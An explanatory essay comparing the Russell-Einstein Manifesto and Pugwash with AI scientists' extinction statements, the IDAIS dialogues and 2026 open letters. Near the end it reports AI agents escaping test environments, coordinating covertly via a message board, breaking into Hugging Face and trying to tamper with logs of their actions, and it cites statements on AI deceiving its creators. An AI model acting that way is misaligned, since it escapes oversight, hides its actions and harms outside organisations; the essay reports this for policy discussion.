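# Scientists' statements on AI risk compared with the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

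## What were the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and the Pugwash Conferences?

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto is a warning about nuclear war that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read out to the press in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein and nine other scientists signed it with him. They told governments and the public that a war fought with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and they called on the world's scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Twenty-two people, nearly all of them scientists, did so in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. That meeting grew into the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs ("Pugwash"), a series of private meetings on arms control that brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Pugwash and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, the manifesto's youngest signatory, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for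 their efforts against nuclear arms. The series continues, and in July 2026 Pugwash reported on a workshop in Rome about AI and nuclear weapons. Many people see a parallel to this history in the extinction warning that AI scientists signed in 2023, and in the meetings between Western and Chinese AI scientists that began the same year.

### The bomb and its fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Such a bomb uses an atomic explosion, which splits heavy atoms, to make light ones fuse, which releases far more energy. The Bikini bomb yielded 15 megatons, a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout, or radioactive dust, landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and its crew of 23, one of whom later died.

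Rotblat had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, but left once it became clear that Germany was not building one. In April 1954 he explained the hydrogen bomb on a BBC television programme on which Russell also appeared. He gave the official account that the bomb had two stages, so its heat and blast were a thousand times greater than at Hiroshima but its radioactivity was only slightly greater. This was wrong, as Rotblat (1998) recalled in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*. Some months later a Japanese scientist showed him measurements from the Lucky Dragon that did not fit a two-stage bomb. Rotblat worked out that there had to be a third stage, in which fast neutrons from the fusion split a layer of uranium, raising the radioactivity by nearly as much as the blast. He published this finding although the British government tried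 to stop him.

The finding meant that a nuclear war could harm people well beyond the blast, because fallout drifts, and nobody knew how far. Rotblat kept Russell informed, and on 23 December 1954 Russell gave a radio talk called "Man's Peril". *Taking a Stand* (Nickerson, 2013), a study of Russell's correspondence, puts the audience at around seven million.

### Collecting the names

The German physicist Max Born was one of the listeners who wrote to Russell. In January 1955 he suggested that an international group of Nobel laureates sign a statement along the lines of the talk. Russell had been considering another plan, in which neutral governments would invite both blocs to negotiate. He dropped it and wrote to Einstein in February. Einstein agreed at once and told him to draft the text.

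Einstein signed the manifesto in April and died a few days later, on the 18th. Russell heard the news from the captain of a plane between Rome and Paris, and assumed the project was over. *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001) says the letter with Einstein's signature was waiting at Russell's hotel.

The eleven signatories were:

- the physicists Max Born (Germany), Percy Bridgman and Albert Einstein (United States), Leopold Infeld (Poland), Frédéric Joliot-Curie (France), Cecil Powell and Joseph Rotblat (Britain), and Hideki Yukawa (Japan)
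- the geneticist Hermann Muller and the chemist Linus Pauling, both American
- Russell himself

Nine of the eleven signatories already held Nobel prizes (Russell's was for literature), the exceptions being Infeld and Rotblat. Russell left Born off the list at the launch and had to issue a correction.

Russell cared more about political balance than about prizes. A well-known anti-communist, he told Joliot-Curie, a declared Communist, that he wanted to work with him because of this difference. But the signatories were less balanced than the phrase "both blocs" suggests. Infeld was the only one from a communist country, and none of the scientists Russell invited from the Soviet Union, China and India signed. The communist side influenced the document mainly through Joliot-Curie, who led the communist-dominated World Peace Council and bargained hard over the wording. The scientists' conference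 was also Joliot-Curie's idea, and Russell was not keen on it at first. In a chapter of *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, the volume that Kraft and Sachse (2020) introduce, the historian Geoffrey Roberts shows that Joliot-Curie had lobbied for a conference since the early 1950s and insisted on it as part of the manifesto.

Many eminent people declined to sign, but none of the main reasons Nickerson draws from their letters was doubt about the danger. Niels Bohr thought the perils were already common knowledge, and he worried about distracting from a United Nations conference on atomic energy that summer. Homi Bhabha, in India, was gathering data on fallout and did not want to prejudice the work by taking a position early. Wolfgang Pauli doubted that scientists alone had the moral force to move governments, or that enough physicists would agree on a text. Otto Hahn and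 Harold Urey objected to some of the other signatories. Urey wrote that he could accept Communists from communist countries but disliked those from democracies.

### What the signatories argued

Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) has the full text, which is short and runs as a single argument.

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto begins with its signatories identifying themselves as members of the human species. They ask readers to set aside their feelings about communism long enough to consider whether that species will survive, and they promise not to use a word that would please one side more than the other. This neutrality is partly tact, but it also follows from their argument. If a nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone, it makes sense to ask how to prevent it, not how one's own side could win.

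The Russell-Einstein Manifesto then says that most people still imagine nuclear war as the destruction of cities. It accepts that London, New York and Moscow would be destroyed, but counts this among the minor disasters, since the world might recover within a few centuries. It considers fallout the greater danger. According to the manifesto, engineers could already build a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. If it exploded near the ground or under water, it would send radioactive particles into the upper air, and these would sink back as dust or rain over an area that nobody could predict. A war with many such bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race".

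The signatories hedge deliberately. They concede that no expert calls the worst outcome certain, and claim only that it is possible and that nobody can rule it out. They add that experts' views on the danger depend on how much they know, not on their politics, and that those who know most are the gloomiest. They offer no evidence for this beyond their own inquiries, though the list of signatories includes people from left and right, which lends it some support. The claim was probably too simple. Lord Adrian, a British physiologist who was in touch with the official studies of radiation and declined to sign, wrote to Russell of a collapse of civilisation and a return to the dark ages, a terrible outcome but not extinction.

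The Russell-Einstein Manifesto then presents a choice: "Shall we put an end to the human race: or shall mankind renounce war?" Its central argument is that banning hydrogen bombs without renouncing war would not be enough, because the ban would collapse once a war began. Even if East and West had agreed in peacetime never to use the bombs, both would start building them, since each would know that if only one side had them, that side would win.

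That reasoning explains why both sides would make the weapons, but it doesn't show that they would use them, since each would also fear retaliation. The signatories nevertheless write in their closing resolution, without arguing for it, that any future world war will "certainly" involve nuclear weapons.

The signatories would still welcome an agreement to give up nuclear weapons as part of a general reduction of arms. They argue that any deal between East and West eases tension, and that this one would lessen the fear of a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor if each side believed the other had really disarmed. Arms controllers call this the problem of verification, or how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. The manifesto does not propose a solution.

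Two of the eleven signatories had reservations, which appear as footnotes in Pugwash's text. Joliot-Curie wanted the call to renounce war to specify war as a way of settling differences between states, which would exclude revolutions and civil wars. He also wanted any limits on national sovereignty to be agreed by all and in the interests of all. Muller accepted the reduction of armaments only if it was balanced and covered every kind of weapon.

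The Russell-Einstein Manifesto makes two modest practical requests. It calls on scientists to hold a conference to assess the danger, and it asks the conference, scientists everywhere and the general public to endorse a resolution addressed to the world's governments. The resolution urges governments to admit publicly that a world war cannot serve their purposes, and to settle all their disputes peacefully. It does not propose a treaty, a limit on weapons or a halt to nuclear tests. The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn gave this as a reason for not signing. He told Russell that American and Soviet leaders had all declared their love of peace already, so asking them to do it again would achieve little and might be useful to Soviet propaganda.

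### From Caxton Hall to Nova Scotia

Russell booked a small room in London's Caxton Hall for the launch but had to move to the largest. He asked Rotblat to chair it in case reporters had technical questions about the bomb. Four days after the launch, Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, wrote to offer money for the conference if it met in Pugwash, where he was born and kept a house for visiting scholars. Some organisers suspected a hoax, because British readers knew Captain Pugwash as a cartoon pirate.

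In any case, the organisers had a better offer from Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru, who wanted the conference in New Delhi. Invitations went out for December 1956, but Russell cancelled after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising broke out. By the time things calmed down, the Indian support was gone, so the organisers cabled Eaton to ask whether his offer still stood, and he said it did.

Getting people to come was hard. Of 64 scientists invited, 30 accepted and 22 made the journey. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, an account from the archive that holds Russell's papers, breaks them down by country:

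| Country | Participants |
|---|---|
| United States | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 3 |
| Japan | 3 |
| Britain | 2 |
| Canada | 2 |
| Australia, Austria, China, France, Poland | 1 each |

Some historians count a fourth Soviet, Vladimir Pavlichenko, who came as an interpreter. At the opening session he translated a statement by Alexander Topchiev, the head of the Soviet group, and added some party propaganda. Eugene Rabinowitch, an American biophysicist who had grown up in Russia, told him that this was not quite what Topchiev had said and gave the correct version.

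Russell, at 85, was too frail to travel and sent a recorded message. The participants split into three groups, on the hazards of radiation, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibilities of scientists. Rotblat had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. The Western and Soviet scientists seemed at first to disagree about the size of the radiation hazard, but they found that they were approaching the problem differently and agreed on a joint report. Rotblat, who was not a neutral judge, attributed the meeting's good temper to scientific training and to the fact that many participants, about 70 per cent of them physicists, already knew each other's work. Before leaving, the participants set up a five-man Continuing Committee to organise more meetings.

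### How the meetings worked

The committee first had to decide what sort of meetings to hold. Russell favoured large ones that would issue resolutions to the world. The physicist Leo Szilard argued vehemently for very small ones that dealt with immediate political problems and aimed to influence governments. Szilard largely got his way. Pugwash came to hold private workshops and somewhat larger annual conferences, with only occasional public rallies. Russell pursued mass protest through the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament instead.

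The working rules were informal, and the committee guarded them closely:

- People came by invitation only, and there was no formal membership.
- They came as individuals and spoke for nobody but themselves.
- The press stayed out of the working discussions.
- Participants could use what they heard, but could not say who had said it.

The Pugwash Conferences were designed to let scientists try out half-formed ideas, which official negotiators can rarely risk doing. The scientists would then quietly pass on anything useful to their governments through personal contacts.

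Soviet participants had little freedom to act as individuals. Kraft and Sachse, whose introduction draws on archives in several countries, describe how communist governments picked scientists they considered reliable, briefed them beforehand and questioned them afterwards. Western participants had more freedom to criticise their governments but, at first, less access to them. In the early 1960s, the US and British governments came to see the conferences as useful and began to send their own people. Henry Kissinger attended, as did President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and the British government adviser Solly Zuckerman. Kraft and Sachse call the idea that scientists could set aside their national loyalties a myth, but one that Pugwash needed because it gave people on both sides a reason to attend and keep talking.

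Both sides also tried to use the meetings for their own ends. In 1960 Topchiev passed on an invitation for Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress that the Soviet government was planning in Moscow. Rotblat opposed it because taking part in an obvious propaganda exercise would have ruined Pugwash's reputation in the West, and the committee turned it down. Afterwards Topchiev took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing it. A British Foreign Office official complained in a letter that it was difficult to get Rotblat to pay any attention to what the government thought.

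Diplomats have names for the different ways in which countries can talk:

- **Track-one diplomacy** means official talks between governments, such as the negotiation of a treaty.
- **Track-two diplomacy** means talks on matters between states by people who do not represent their governments.
- **Track 1.5** means unofficial talks in which some government officials take part.

Pugwash began as track two diplomacy, and historians usually classify it that way. After serving government advisers began attending, some of its meetings came close to track 1.5, although everyone still officially spoke for themselves.

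## How alike are the AI scientists' statements and the nuclear ones, and who says so?

The nearest AI equivalent of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto is a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction (the "CAIS statement"), published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and signed by many leading AI scientists. The nearest equivalent of Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety ("IDAIS"), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists that began in October 2023. IDAIS resembles Pugwash quite closely. The CAIS statement shares the manifesto's concern with human extinction and has equally eminent signatories, but it lacks the manifesto's argument and demands.

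### Twenty-two words

The CAIS signatories' entire statement is 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the best-known signatories. They include the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They are the two most cited computer scientists, and both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Other signatories include professors from Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia, and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The leaders of Meta, another big AI developer, did not sign.

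The CAIS statement is a single sentence, so it gives people much less to argue about than the Russell-Einstein Manifesto did, which probably helps explain how the Center got such different people to sign. But its signatories don't say how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is, who should act or what they should do. The signatories of 1955 named a mechanism, radioactive fallout, and asked governments to renounce war. They were also writing about a weapon that already existed, whereas the CAIS statement concerns AI systems that nobody had yet built.

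### Four meetings

Bengio convened the first IDAIS meeting with Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. They met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before governments held their first AI Safety Summit. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran the event. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the aim was to reach a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for more cooperation. In their statement, the participants called for "coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance".

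Participants in the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, were more specific. They proposed red lines that AI systems or their developers must never cross. According to IDAIS, they wanted to prohibit developing AI that could replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators. They also wanted to prohibit AI that would help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads.

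In Venice, in September 2024, the scientists worked on how to enforce such lines. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reprints their recommendations:

- States would create an international body to ensure that each of them adopted minimum precautions, such as a register of AI models.
- Developers would have to show their own government that a system would not cross the red lines. They would do so with a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the chance of harm is low, as engineers do in other dangerous industries.
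- If a model passed an early-warning threshold, the state could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release.
- Global funds would pay for independent research on safety and verification, and would grow until they equalled a third of AI research and development.

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto left verification unsolved. The Venice participants named some possible methods, including outside audits and monitoring devices on AI chips, but accepted that researchers still had to develop and test them.

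The fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, dealt mainly with deception. The participants wrote that some AI systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked governments to make developers test advanced models before release and monitor them afterwards. They repeated the call for red lines, this time insisting that countries be able to verify them. They also urged researchers to work on systems that are safe by design. They again took the text to senior Chinese officials and executives.

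The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place. Chinese and Western scientists had another place to meet in May, when Singapore organised its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2026) lists people from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and the Chinese technology company Huawei. A government hosts that series, which aims mainly to increase investment in safety research, so it is further from the Pugwash model than IDAIS is.

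### Point by point

| | Russell-Einstein Manifesto | CAIS statement | Pugwash | IDAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Form** | A short essay with a resolution | One sentence | Private meetings | Meetings that each produce a signed public statement |
| **Demand** | Governments should renounce war; scientists should confer | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Various ideas for arms control | Red lines, safety tests, verification, an international body |
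| **Addressee** | Governments, scientists and the public | Nobody in particular | Governments, through personal contacts | Governments and AI developers |
| **Rival powers** | One signatory from Poland, none from the Soviet Union or China | Professors from Chinese universities | Three Soviets and one Chinese among the first 22 participants | About half of the 32 signatories in Shanghai worked in China |
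| **Ties to the builders** | No signatory ran a weapons programme | Heads of three leading AI companies signed | Government advisers attended from the early 1960s | Staff of American and Chinese AI companies signed |
| **What followed** | Pugwash, two years later | No meetings of its own | Still meets | Four meetings by July 2025 |

IDAIS now has a better balance between the rival powers than Pugwash had at the start, but only four of the 19 people who signed its first statement, at Ditchley Park, worked in China.

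IDAIS also combines the public resolutions that Russell favoured with the small, influential meetings that Szilard wanted. Its participants publish a statement and then discuss it with officials. But scientists who expect to sign a public text at the end of a meeting might be less willing to raise half-formed ideas, and much of the point of Pugwash was to let scientists do that.

Like Pugwash, IDAIS is track-two diplomacy that sometimes comes close to track 1.5. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed the last three statements, and a serving official from Singapore's media and technology regulator signed the one in Venice.

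The two histories differ most in who builds the technology. Governments built the bombs, so a university physicist could oppose them without opposing an employer. Private companies build most advanced AI, and many of the scientists who understand it best work for them or used to. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were warning about the products of their own industry. Executives of the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and StepFun have signed IDAIS statements, and so has a researcher at Anthropic. Having signatories from industry helps if the aim is an agreement that companies will keep, but it also makes the warnings easier to dismiss as self-interested, a charge nobody could plausibly have made against Einstein.

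### Later statements ask for more

The CAIS statement offered no remedy, but an open letter of March 2023 had already called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, and the IDAIS statements of 2024 went into much more detail. Several more public statements made specific demands in 2025 and 2026. In September 2025 the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate, announced a call for international red lines in a speech at the United Nations. CoinGeek quotes her argument that cooperation against cross-border threats is "the only rational way to pursue national interests". The signatories wanted governments to agree on the red lines by the end of 2026. Neither the CAIS statement nor the Russell-Einstein Manifesto had set a deadline.

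A month later, another open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio signed this letter too. Riehl (2026) notes in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that it is one of many they have backed.

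The Rome Declaration of July 2026 is the text closest in spirit to the 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto. It came out of a three-day assembly at the Vatican's estate in Castel Gandolfo, which had more than 200 participants according to the Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin's *AI for peace* (2026) reports that over a dozen Nobel laureates signed the declaration in Rome on 16 July. Its full text, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), ends with the manifesto's best-known line, "remember your humanity, and forget the rest".

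Unlike the manifesto, the Rome Declaration makes several specific requests. Its signatories want a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, the most advanced kind, with shared means of verification. They want a treaty against the reckless use of AI in the command and launch of nuclear weapons. They also say that no organisation should start fully automated "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless it can monitor and stop the process.

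Later that month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies made a similar but more cautious request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They argue that competitive pressure is too strong for any company or country to slow down alone, which recalls the manifesto's point about hydrogen bombs in wartime.

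*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) supplied the kind of technical argument that the CAIS statement had left out. Its 22 contributors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. It defines an intelligence explosion as a speed-up in which AI makes years of progress in months or less. AI systems that do research improve the next generation of AI systems, which then do research better and faster. But new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

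A quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort, captures the balance between these two forces once AI does all the research:

- If *r* is below 1, progress fades.
- If *r* equals 1, progress continues at the same rate.
- If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other obstacle, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. They concede that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent this acceleration. They make the same kind of claim as the manifesto does about fallout, that nobody can be sure of the worst outcome but it is likely enough that governments should prepare.

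Their proposals are detailed but tentative. They want governments to consider making companies report how far they have automated their research, to develop ways of slowing it, and to negotiate international agreements with the means to verify them. The paper is also much less of an East-West document than the IDAIS statements. None of the 22 gives a Chinese affiliation, although the team had the paper translated into Chinese.

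The narrowest of these texts may be the easiest to act on. In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), published in October, 420 scientists responded to several incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. They asked developers to start immediately keeping models capable of cyberattacks off the internet by default. They also asked for an international body to set standards for containing such models, record every failure, and eventually make those records public. Reuters (2026), in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, counted signatories from 34 countries. At least one signatory teaches at Tsinghua.

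Siegbahn complained that the Russell-Einstein Manifesto asked for little more than fine words. That complaint would not apply to the October letter, which asks companies to take specific steps, though these are a far smaller request than the manifesto's call to renounce war.

### Who draws the parallel

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compared AI with nuclear weapons from the start. In the 2023 press release its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb". He was referring to the early 1940s, before the bomb existed, whereas Russell and Einstein wrote ten years after Hiroshima. The earlier period is a better match for the CAIS statement, because the signatories hoped to act before the dangerous systems existed.

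The participants in Beijing wrote that during the Cold War "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" and that humanity needed to coordinate again. They did not name Pugwash, and they credited governments as well as scientists.

Gardels does name Pugwash. After recounting the manifesto and the 1957 meeting, he describes IDAIS as "a similarly urgent exchange across divides". He is not a neutral observer, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which helped host the Venice meeting. He also mistakenly places the first IDAIS meeting at Bletchley Park, where the governments' summit took place, instead of Ditchley Park. He puts his hope in "a group of disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside. That description fits Rotblat well but IDAIS less so, because its signatories include company executives and researchers.

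Pugwash, an organising partner of the assembly that produced the Rome Declaration, also makes the comparison. Its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) calls the parallels with the dawn of the nuclear age "stark", and its Secretary General, Karen Hallberg, told the assembly that humanity was at "another historic crossroads". But most of the discussion Pugwash describes was about AI in the hands of nuclear-armed states: its use in nuclear command, autonomous weapons, and crises that escalate at machine speed. Pugwash treats AI largely as a new part of the nuclear problem, while IDAIS and the CAIS signatories worry more about AI that escapes human control.

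### The objections and the replies

Some critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. A Nature editorial took this view in June 2023, a few weeks after the CAIS statement, and added that such talk served the technology companies' agenda. Hendrycks had tried to answer the first point in the statement's press release. He listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks and said that companies and governments needed to "also" confront the risk to human existence. A person can consistently worry about both, but it remains unclear whether politicians with limited time will deal with both. Some later texts make the conflict less sharp. The Rome Declaration covers job losses and information warfare, and the October letter is about break-ins that have already happened.

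The point about company interests has lasted longer. Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026), a Chinese business site's article about *Pacing the Frontier*, says that regulation would help the big firms by making it harder to enter the market. It also accepts that the employees have a real reason for concern, because AI is becoming more capable faster than people can check and fix it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Wildeford said the companies want the option to slow down later, with a third party's support.

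The employees answer that no firm can slow down alone. That is a good reason to want common rules, but a firm that wanted rules to suit itself would say the same. The demands of scientists outside the companies are more telling. In September 2026 six big technology firms, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures with no formal means of enforcement. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that more than 100 experts called for independent oversight of the leading AI companies that same month. The October signatories, mostly academics, then argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. They also want the industry's failures published, which makes it hard to see them as a front for the industry.

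Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. According to Reuters, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. In the best-known incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

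The October signatories partly agree with LeCun. They accept that one can see the incidents as an irresponsible lapse in ordinary security, which stronger test environments would have prevented. But they think the incidents also show that developers cannot yet predict what their models will do, and they ask for work on both problems. Their reply seems right, though limited. A better barrier would have stopped the agents, but it would not explain why they tried to get out. Their recommendations also don't depend on extinction being possible, so LeCun's objection weakens the CAIS statement more than the letter.

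LeCun's refusal also differs in kind from those Russell received, since doubt about the danger was not among the main reasons people gave Russell for declining. AI scientists disagree about the danger itself, though LeCun's side may not be the larger one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

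## Did Pugwash bring nuclear agreements sooner?

Pugwash probably helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. It seems to have mattered less for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. In both cases the governments also had strong reasons of their own to agree, and nobody can say how much sooner the treaties came because of the scientists, if at all.

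### How unofficial talks could matter

Scientists who cannot sign anything for a government might still help a treaty along:

- They can agree on technical facts, such as how small an explosion instruments can detect, which leaves official negotiators less to argue about.
- They can try out a proposal without committing anyone to it, so no government loses face if the other side laughs.
- Those who advise ministers can take a good idea home with them.
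- They can keep talking when a crisis has stopped their governments from doing so.

Rotblat described Pugwash as a channel where ideas "could be ventilated before they were taken up officially" (quoted in Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, 2018). Klaus Gottstein, a German physicist who served as a science attaché in Washington, writes in *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations* that scientists have the most influence early on, when negotiators are still setting the agenda and clarifying the issues. If so, their influence is hard to trace, because many other people handle an idea before anyone signs a treaty.

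The contacts had a mixed record in crises. Pugwash met in Vermont in September 1961 even though the Soviet Union had just resumed nuclear tests. But after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Czechoslovak group begged the Continuing Committee to keep the invasion off the next year's agenda. The committee refused, and the group's participation ended bitterly.

### The test ban

By the late 1950s both superpowers said they wanted to stop nuclear tests. The Soviet government wanted to stop first and arrange checks on compliance later, while the Americans wanted the checks first. Other countries could detect an explosion in the air or the sea from far away, but underground tests were hard to check for because they looked much like small earthquakes.

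In 1958 official experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed on what a network of listening posts could do. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, they estimated that with enough posts the network could identify at least 90 per cent of tremors as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The unidentified tremors might still lead to as many as 100 demands for inspection a year.

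This technical consensus did not last. When experts met again in 1959, they interpreted the seismic data along national lines, as an article in Physics Today describes, and the Americans kept stressing the limits of monitoring. Those talks were official, so the scientists were under instructions. Still, the episode suggests that scientific training is not enough to make rivals agree.

The Soviet government also had a military reason to dislike inspectors. At a Harvard panel, the biologist Matthew Meselson explained that the Soviets had fewer missiles than the Americans and saw secrecy as making up for this (Bevard, 1962, *Faculty Group Speaks on Consequences of*). Inspectors looking for a test site might find out where the missiles were.

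At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed reducing the need for inspectors by putting sealed, automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on each side's territory. According to the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group, the stations would stand unmanned in areas with many earthquakes, and an international body or the other side would supervise the equipment and the collection of data. The host country could then avoid admitting permanent foreign staff without requiring the other side to trust readings that the host had taken alone.

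Khrushchev took up the idea within months. In a letter to Kennedy in December 1962, he offered three sealed stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. This is the best evidence that Pugwash influenced the test ban talks, because a head of government adopted a proposal that scientists from both sides had already discussed. The American government was more cautious and wanted sealed stations to supplement inspections and its own detection network, not replace them.

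The two sides then argued over the number of inspections. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the Americans came down from 10 or 12 to seven, while the Soviets refused to go above three. The Soviets had already offered three between 1959 and 1961. Informal hints can cause misunderstandings as well as clear them up. Khrushchev thought an American negotiator had said that two to four inspections would be enough, but Kennedy replied that the negotiator had mentioned only eight to ten.

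The number of inspections depended on how much risk of cheating to accept, which was a political question that science could not settle. Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 7 per cent chance of finding it with seven visits, and a 3 per cent chance with three. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and even a small chance of being caught might deter a cheat. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to agree with him on how much risk to accept.

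In July 1963 the governments avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in August, covers only the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where each country could watch for tests from outside the other's territory. It therefore requires no inspections or sealed stations.

The United States and Britain had already offered a partial ban in August 1962, shortly before the London conference, but the Soviet Union rejected it and changed its position only over the next eleven months. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both leaders, is a likelier reason for the change than the black boxes. Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China probably also made him keener on a deal with the West. Pugwash was also not the only unofficial channel, since the American journalist Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev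 in spring 1963.

Pugwash may have done more through public opinion. Its founders had helped alert people to fallout, and the historian John Krige points out that the US State Department's own account of the treaty links its origins to public concern about fallout (in Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*). This fear also helps explain why a partial ban was enough for many people, since underground tests release much less fallout.

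The arms race continued through underground tests. In 1973 a U.S. Senate subcommittee was still holding hearings on how to get a complete test ban. In 1992, leading members of Pugwash wrote to Presidents Bush and Yeltsin to ask for one, as Spector reported in *Top Scientists Send Nuclear Test Ban Plea To Bush, Yeltsin*.

### Missile defences

In the 1960s many American scientists came to think that missile defences, though they only shoot down incoming weapons, would intensify the arms race. Their argument rested on deterrence, the idea that neither side will attack if the other can still strike back.

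Suppose a surprise attack would leave the Soviet Union with 100 missiles. If American defences could stop four out of five, only 20 would get through. To get 100 through, the Soviet Union would need 500 to survive the attack, so it would build many more. The United States would respond to Soviet defences in the same way. Both sides would spend heavily and end up no safer, and in a crisis each might be more tempted to strike first.

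At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that the United States and the Soviet Union should limit or ban missile defences to preserve the threat of retaliation. The Soviet participants did not accept this at first, and Evangelista and colleagues describe the Americans working hard to persuade them. The Americans continued the argument at later conferences and in a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of Pugwash.

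If the argument reached the Soviet leaders this way, it took years. In June 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same case to Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin at a summit in New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it and argued for weapons that protect people. But a year later the Soviet government agreed to discuss limits on both missiles and defences against them. Official talks began in November 1969, and in May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each.

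In an influential 1992 article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler argued that American experts worked out the theory of arms control by the early 1960s, won over their own government and then spread the theory to the Soviet Union. Adler called these experts an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share beliefs about how a problem works and what to do about it. He described Pugwash as a kind of "switchboard" that connected people.

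Soviet leaders also had practical reasons to change their minds. The United States had announced a missile defence in September 1967, and was developing missiles with several warheads, which could overwhelm the defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. But the same facts could have persuaded the Soviet government to build more defences. The American argument gave it a reason to prefer a limit on both sides, and Soviet scientists had been hearing that argument for four years before their government agreed to talks. The case for influence is therefore stronger here than for the test ban.

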